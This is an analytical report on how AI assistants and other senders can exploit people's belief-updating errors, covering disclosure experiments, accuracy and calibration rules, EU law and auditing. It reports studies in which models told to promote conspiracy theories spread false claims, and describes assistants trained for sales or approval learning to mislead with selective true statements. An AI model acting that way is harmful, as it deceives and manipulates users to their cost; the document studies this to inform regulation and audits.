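*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were predicting the receivers' error and exploiting it.

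Guests in this position need a rule that makes every hotel publish its grade. Letting clean hotels advertise their grades is not enough, just as the honest hotel's adverts did not end hidden parking fees. Similarly, if AI assistants without sponsors tell users they have none, many users will probably still not become suspicious of assistants that say nothing about sponsors.

### Disclosing who pays

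*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosing financial conflicts of interest. Advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for other participants, who earned more for more accurate guesses of their own. When the advisers' conflict of interest was disclosed, participants did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and advisers exaggerated more. Some advisers felt that disclosure gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and they also had a strategic reason to do so, which was to offset the discount they expected.

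An invented example shows how these effects combine. A jar holds $20, and an adviser who gains from a high guess says it holds $24. If his client doesn't know about his incentive, she guesses $24. If she does know, she takes $4 off whatever he says. But he now says $30, so she guesses $26 and is off by $6 instead of $4.

Disclosure's effect on advisers has replicated more consistently than its effect on the people they advise. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but it found little or no effect on whether clients guessed higher, guessed less accurately or discounted the advice more. Sunita Sah repeated that experiment in 2019 and found the same pattern.

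The effect of disclosure on advisers can also reverse, depending on what they think the norm is. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure makes advice more biased when advisers think the norm is to look after themselves, and less biased when they think clients come first. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed that disclosure lowers people's trust in advice but can make them worry that refusing it would look like an accusation.

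Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In practice, a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe his own advice.

Field evidence is no clearer. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on drug companies' payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, a disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, so it may have discouraged unbiased prescribing as well as biased prescribing. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors.

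Expertise may not help either. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a medical journal that randomly assigned which of 838 reviewers would see authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations. Carnegie Mellon University reports that seeing them did not change the reviewers' recommendations, even when the authors had declared a conflict. The reviewers may have judged the methods on their merits, or they may have failed to discount for the conflict, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

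Disclosure cannot ease a chatbot's conscience, because it has none, and users are unlikely to worry about offending it. The strategic problem would remain, however. If a company trained its assistant to increase sales, and a "sponsored" label made users discount the assistant's praise, the training would favour stronger praise. The experiments described here cannot detect this change because they all hold the chatbot fixed.

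### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The British experiment took place in the week before that date, and it suggests that when a chatbot is offered openly, people mostly know this already. The rule could matter more when a chatbot passes as a human, as in the experiment on COVID-19.

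Some American states have taken a similar approach. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's law requires one at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

European rules on advertising and feeds require more disclosure. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must mark adverts as adverts, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the main reasons why a user is seeing each one. They must also describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Regulation 2024/900, which does not cover chatbots, requires political adverts to carry the sponsor's name and, if they are targeted using personal data, an explanation of the targeting logic.

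| What the rule makes the sender reveal | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| That a chatbot is an AI | Little effect if users already know, mixed results if they would otherwise think it human |
| Who paid for an advert | People often discount too little, and advisers may exaggerate more |
| The main parameters of a recommender | No direct test here, and the text is far from the items it describes |
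| A chatbot's persuasive goal (none of these rules requires it) | About half the persuasive effect |

Describing the ranking parameters would do little to help the reader of the five good reviews. A marketplace whose software learns from clicks could truthfully tell her that it ranks reviews by predicted engagement, and she would still not know that 120 of the 200 reviews were negative. Naming the sponsor also has limits. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books in their experiment, the chatbots' sales talk worked almost as well as it did without the labels.

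### A disclosure aimed at the error

A better disclosure would appear next to the message and supply the reasoning step that the receiver tends to get wrong. For correlation neglect, this could be a line above five posts stating that they all repeat one report. For selection neglect, it would be the number of items on each side that the page or chatbot left out.

Correcting base-rate neglect requires disclosing something other than the base rate. The running-shoe shop could tell shoppers how often its badge is right: "Of every 100 shoppers who saw this badge, the shoe suited 43." That figure already combines the prior with the strength of the signal, so the shopper doesn't have to. If shoppers update with the average exponents from urn experiments that showed signals one at a time, the note would raise the belief of a shopper who saw the badge from 35% to 43%. A matching note for shoppers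 who saw no badge would lower their belief from 17% to 11%. A general warning can't raise one group's belief and lower the other's. The shop could estimate these figures from returns and a survey of buyers.

For the judges, such a note would state what share of defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty. If a judge adopted that share as her belief, the prosecutor would have to treat her as a Bayesian.

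| Judge | Correct verdicts per 100 without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 54.2 | 70 |
| Correlation neglect, five copies | 40.9 | 70 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.3) | 78.8 | 70 |

The note stops the prosecutor from exploiting the first two judges, but it also removes the third judge's protection, because the prosecutor no longer has to bring her stronger evidence. Whitmeyer's theorem implies that no disclosure can be guaranteed to help everyone who updates incorrectly. A regulator would do best to require such notes where receivers' errors favour the sender, as they do with copied messages and selected reviews.

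The sender also writes the disclosure, so he could slant it too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* recommends making statements of purpose binding and open to audit, and counts in a disclosure need the same treatment. An auditor would have to decide which reviews or past cases are counted, because a shop that chose its own comparison group could make almost any badge look reliable.

Researchers could compare people's guesses about the jar of coins with its true value, but none of the AI persuasion experiments described here compared beliefs after a disclosure with the Bayesian posterior. The tests suggested earlier for feeds and chatbots, which use questions with known answers, could make this comparison if researchers gave different participants different disclosure notes. The tests would need to include cases where the sender has left nothing out, so that a note that only makes people more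 suspicious would score badly.

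## Limits on what a system may say, optimise or learn

Disclosure rules rely on the user to correct her own belief. Other rules limit what a system may say, what its developer may train it to achieve, or what it may find out about the user.

### Requiring accuracy

The simplest rule forbids false statements. Costello and colleagues tested a similar rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The next table leaves out GPT-5.2, which behaved differently from the other models.

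| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

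Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, though, large shifts were more often towards the truth: 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

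Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by almost two thirds but left the model about as good at debunking. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began to argue against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

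GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. The researchers told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average.

Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew that the model had misled people, and someone who talks to a dishonest chatbot at home would not get one.

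An accuracy rule does not stop a model from misleading people with true statements. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues suggest that it emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context. The chatbot that mentions only the six facts in its favour would pass a fact-check, and so would five posts that repeat one true report.

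A sender can exploit some errors even if he leaves nothing out. Suppose 2% of a health app's users have a certain condition. The app's test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm to 10% of healthy users. The app's assistant sells a €400 treatment that is worth €800 to someone with the condition and nothing to anyone else. A user should therefore buy it only if she is at least 50% sure she has the condition.

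After a positive result, the assistant tells the user all three percentages. The correct belief is 15.5%, but a user with base-rate neglect (α = 0.5, β = 1) treats the prior odds of 1 to 49 as 1 to 7, multiplies them by 9 and becomes 56% sure. She buys the treatment and loses €276 on average, although everything the assistant told her was true.

### Requiring calibration

A stricter rule would make the assistant state the probability that she has the condition, and require its probabilities to be calibrated. If it told her 15.5% and she believed it, she would not buy. Feng and Tang see this as a practical substitute for the commitment assumption. The user doesn't need to know the prior or apply Bayes' rule, and the sender doesn't need to fix a scheme in advance, as long as his average error stays within a limit.

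But a calibrated forecast can give very little information. In an example adapted from Feng and Tang, a product has a 30% chance of suiting each shopper in one half of the market and a 90% chance of suiting each shopper in the other half, and the seller knows which half each shopper belongs to. He is perfectly calibrated whether he tells each shopper the figure for her half or tells everyone the average, 60%. If shoppers buy at 60% or above, he sells to half of them under the first policy and to all of them under the second. So a perfectly calibrated seller, like the prosecutor who faces a Bayesian judge, can't exploit an updating error but can still choose how much to reveal.

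Allowing small errors gives a sender more room to persuade, as it did for the prosecutor. Feng and Tang show that when the sender's payoff depends only on what the user does, his best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle correctly. Neural networks often show similar overconfidence without anyone intending to mislead, so an auditor could infer little about motive from this pattern alone. Tightening the limit doesn't always help the user. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, she does better when small errors are allowed than under perfect calibration, because the sender changes what he reveals.

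A regulator who relied on calibration would therefore also have to require the sender to use what he knows about each case.

### Limits on objectives and learning

If a company trained the health assistant to increase sales, the assistant could learn to give the three percentages instead of the 15.5% without anyone asking it to exploit users. Banning training for sales would remove that incentive, but training on users' approval can also teach a system to mislead people, as it did with the assistant that lied about bookings.

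Regulators could instead make bad sales unprofitable. Suppose the company earns €100 from each treatment but has to pay €120 whenever a buyer turns out not to have the condition. A buyer who tests positive has an 84.5% chance of not having it, so the expected payment is about €101 and the company would lose money on the sale. A sale to someone with a 50% chance of having the condition would still be profitable. This works only if someone can later check who had the condition, so it would be of little use for political opinions.

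Limits on what a system may learn can also protect people. Suppose a prosecutor faces a group of judges, half of whom are Bayesian and half of whom neglect base rates with an α of 0.5. If he knows each judge's type, he designs a different investigation for each type and gets 67.9% of defendants convicted on average. If a rule stops him from finding out their types, he has to use one design for all of them.

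| Prosecutor's approach | Convictions per 100, all judges | Correct verdicts per 100, judges with base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Different design for each type | 67.9 | 54.2 |
| One design, aimed at base-rate neglect | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| One design, aimed at Bayesians | 60 | 70 |

The Bayesian judges acquit everyone if the evidence is too weak, so the prosecutor does best to use the design meant for them. The biased judges then no longer make the extra mistakes he had been causing. But if the biased judges make up more than 79% of the total, they lose this protection, because he does better to use the design meant for them and give up on persuading the Bayesian ones. The rule can also do harm, since the customer who distrusted the brand got better evidence only because the firm knew about her distrust.

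To keep a sender from learning a user's errors, a rule would have to stop the system from adjusting the strength of its evidence to that person's past decisions. A ban on buying or building user profiles would not be enough, because the sender could still weaken the evidence a little after each success until the user refused, as in the methods for inferring errors from choices.

### Advisers with different aims

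Users can also protect themselves by consulting several advisers. Suppose a defence lawyer can order conclusive tests. He tests the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's best design reports as guilty and clears the 30 who are innocent. If he tried to win acquittals for guilty defendants by leaving the judge in doubt, the prosecutor could test them too. Each side gains by revealing the truth wherever doubt favours the other, so the judge gets all 100 verdicts right. The lawyer's tests would also protect a judge with base-rate neglect, because proof of innocence outweighs any prior.

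Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their theory of persuasion to several senders in 2016. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI advisers that hold long conversations with a user. In its example, a doctor consults medical AI models designed to promote both patients' recovery and their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two models, each promoting a different drug, and each model's objective assigns 1 to a recovery and 0.5 to a prescription of its sponsor's drug. Averaged over the two models, prescribing either drug adds 0.25, so the biases cancel out and the average objective ranks the two drugs as the doctor does.

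Collina and colleagues prove that a user can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser if some weighted average of her advisers' aims is close to her own. One version assumes that she knows every adviser's policy and responds optimally, and that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action. Another allows her to sometimes choose a slightly worse action. In a third, she evaluates all the advisers and uses only the one that serves her best.

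An experiment also tested how plausible the condition is. It used 100 AI personas, created by rewording one set of instructions, to judge ethical scenarios and films. A weighted mixture of the personas' judgments matched the original much better than any single persona's did. This supports the condition, but does not show that real companies compete in the way the theory requires.

The doctor is no longer protected if the advisers share a bias. If some patients need no drug, both models still gain from a prescription, so neither has much reason to advise against one. The same happens in the health app if every other adviser also sells the treatment. But an insurer's assistant would gain from telling the user that her chance of having the condition is only 15.5%.

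Correlation neglect can also undo the benefit. Suppose a patient is 50% sure that a treatment works. One study supports it with a likelihood ratio of 3, and another counts against it with a ratio of 1/4, so the correct belief is 43%. She asks four assistants, and three cite the first study while one cites the second. If she counts each answer as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by 27/4 and becomes 87% sure. With only two assistants, one citing each study, she would have reached the correct 43%. Collina and colleagues' third version avoids this problem because a user who relies on a single adviser doesn't combine answers.

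### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret the bans. The first, Article 5(1)(a), has four main conditions, and a court would have to apply all four to the health assistant.

| Condition | Does the health assistant meet it? |
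|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Disputable |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably, since a correct updater would not buy |
| They cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to | Doubtful for a loss of €276 |

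The harm must also follow from the distorted behaviour, and the distortion from the technique.

The guidelines can be read either way on the second condition. They describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, and base-rate neglect is such a bias. But under the same guidelines, the ban does not cover a system that appeals to emotions while remaining transparent and accurate, and the assistant's owner would argue that the same should hold for accurate statistics. He could not avoid the ban just by showing that nobody intended the effect, because it covers effects as well as aims, unless the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

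The fourth condition is probably harder to meet. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the relevant factors include how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A dangerous treatment would be more likely to meet the condition than a useless one. The guidelines also tell authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The health assistant would therefore probably not be banned. Under the guidelines, companies that provide general-purpose chatbots are still expected to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release.

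Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with a requirement of significant harm. The list is closed and does not include base-rate neglect, so this ban would apply only if the assistant exploited a listed vulnerability, for instance by singling out older users who found the figures hard to interpret. The guidelines' examples include advertising predatory loans and similar products in poor areas.

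The guidelines are not binding, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under these bans.

Consumer law is easier to apply to the assistant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading and aggressive sales practices. Under the directive, a practice can distort behaviour if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, even without proof that it did. But the average consumer is a poor standard for judging a system that adapts its messages to each person. The Court of Justice's 2024 Compass Banca judgment helps a little by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

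The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace this directive with a regulation. It is not yet law. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after they enter into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The ban on distortion doesn't require a false statement or significant harm, so it could cover the health assistant if a regulator accepted that the assistant's choice of figures was part of running an interface.

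Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the proposal's wording still requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the person's judgment, so an ordinary error in updating beliefs would be unlikely to qualify.

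The proposal does less to limit what systems learn and optimise. It would ban traders from using profiling to target adverts if they are reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if they use sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not include it. A company that inferred that an adult neglects base rates could apparently still use this to choose her adverts, as long as it did not use sensitive data.

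The proposal mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage excessive use, such as endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises this for leaving users to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Companies could therefore continue to train systems for engagement.

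### Developers' own rules

Some AI companies' rules for their models require more than accuracy. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, or exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule that its models should not steer users to serve the models' own agenda, for example by leaving out certain viewpoints. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That framework addresses harm on a severe scale, so a health assistant that oversells a treatment would fall well below its threshold.

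Models do not always behave as such rules suggest. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, all the models had their default safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 still tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, Gemini 3 Pro in 88%, and GPT-5.2 in only 21%. Testing a model's behaviour is therefore more informative than reading its developer's policy.

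### Auditing for exploitation

None of these rules directly measures whether a system exploits errors in how users update their beliefs. An auditor could measure this by comparing users' choices with the choices a correct updater would make after the same messages.

Suppose 10,000 people use the health app. Of these, 1,160 test positive, and 180 of those have the condition. The auditor gives a random tenth of users a different message after a positive result: "Of every 1,000 people with your result, 155 have the condition." The others see the assistant's usual three percentages. The purchase figures in this table are invented.

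| Message after a positive result | Users | Bought the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Three percentages | 1,044 | 626 (60%) |
| Plain statement of the chance | 116 | 9 (8%) |

With the values assumed earlier, a correct updater would never buy. A real auditor wouldn't know how much each user valued the treatment, but could still detect the error. Both messages justify the same belief, so a correct updater would make the same choice after either one, whatever the treatment was worth to her. The gap of 52 percentage points is therefore evidence of an updating error. It amounts to about 545 extra purchases, which cost users about €150,000 if those buyers had the condition as often as everyone else who tested positive.

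The plain statement might simply discourage people from buying. To check this, the auditor could repeat the comparison with users who have a family history of the condition. If 20% of these users have the condition, those who test positive should believe there is a 69% chance that they have it, and most of them should buy after either message. If the plain statement sharply reduced their purchases too, it would be discouraging people instead of correcting an error.

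The auditor also has to show that the assistant benefits from the error because of its sales goal. He could run a copy without that goal and see which message it chooses. If the copy states the 15.5% and the original gives only the three percentages, the sales goal caused the difference.

When a system selects what to show, as the shop did with its reviews, the auditor would also have to tell some users how the system chose, as in the chatbot test suggested earlier.

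The comparison can even work for political opinions, where nobody can calculate the correct belief. An auditor could show some people a report once, and show others the same report five times with a note that all five are copies. Someone who updates correctly would end up with the same opinion either way.
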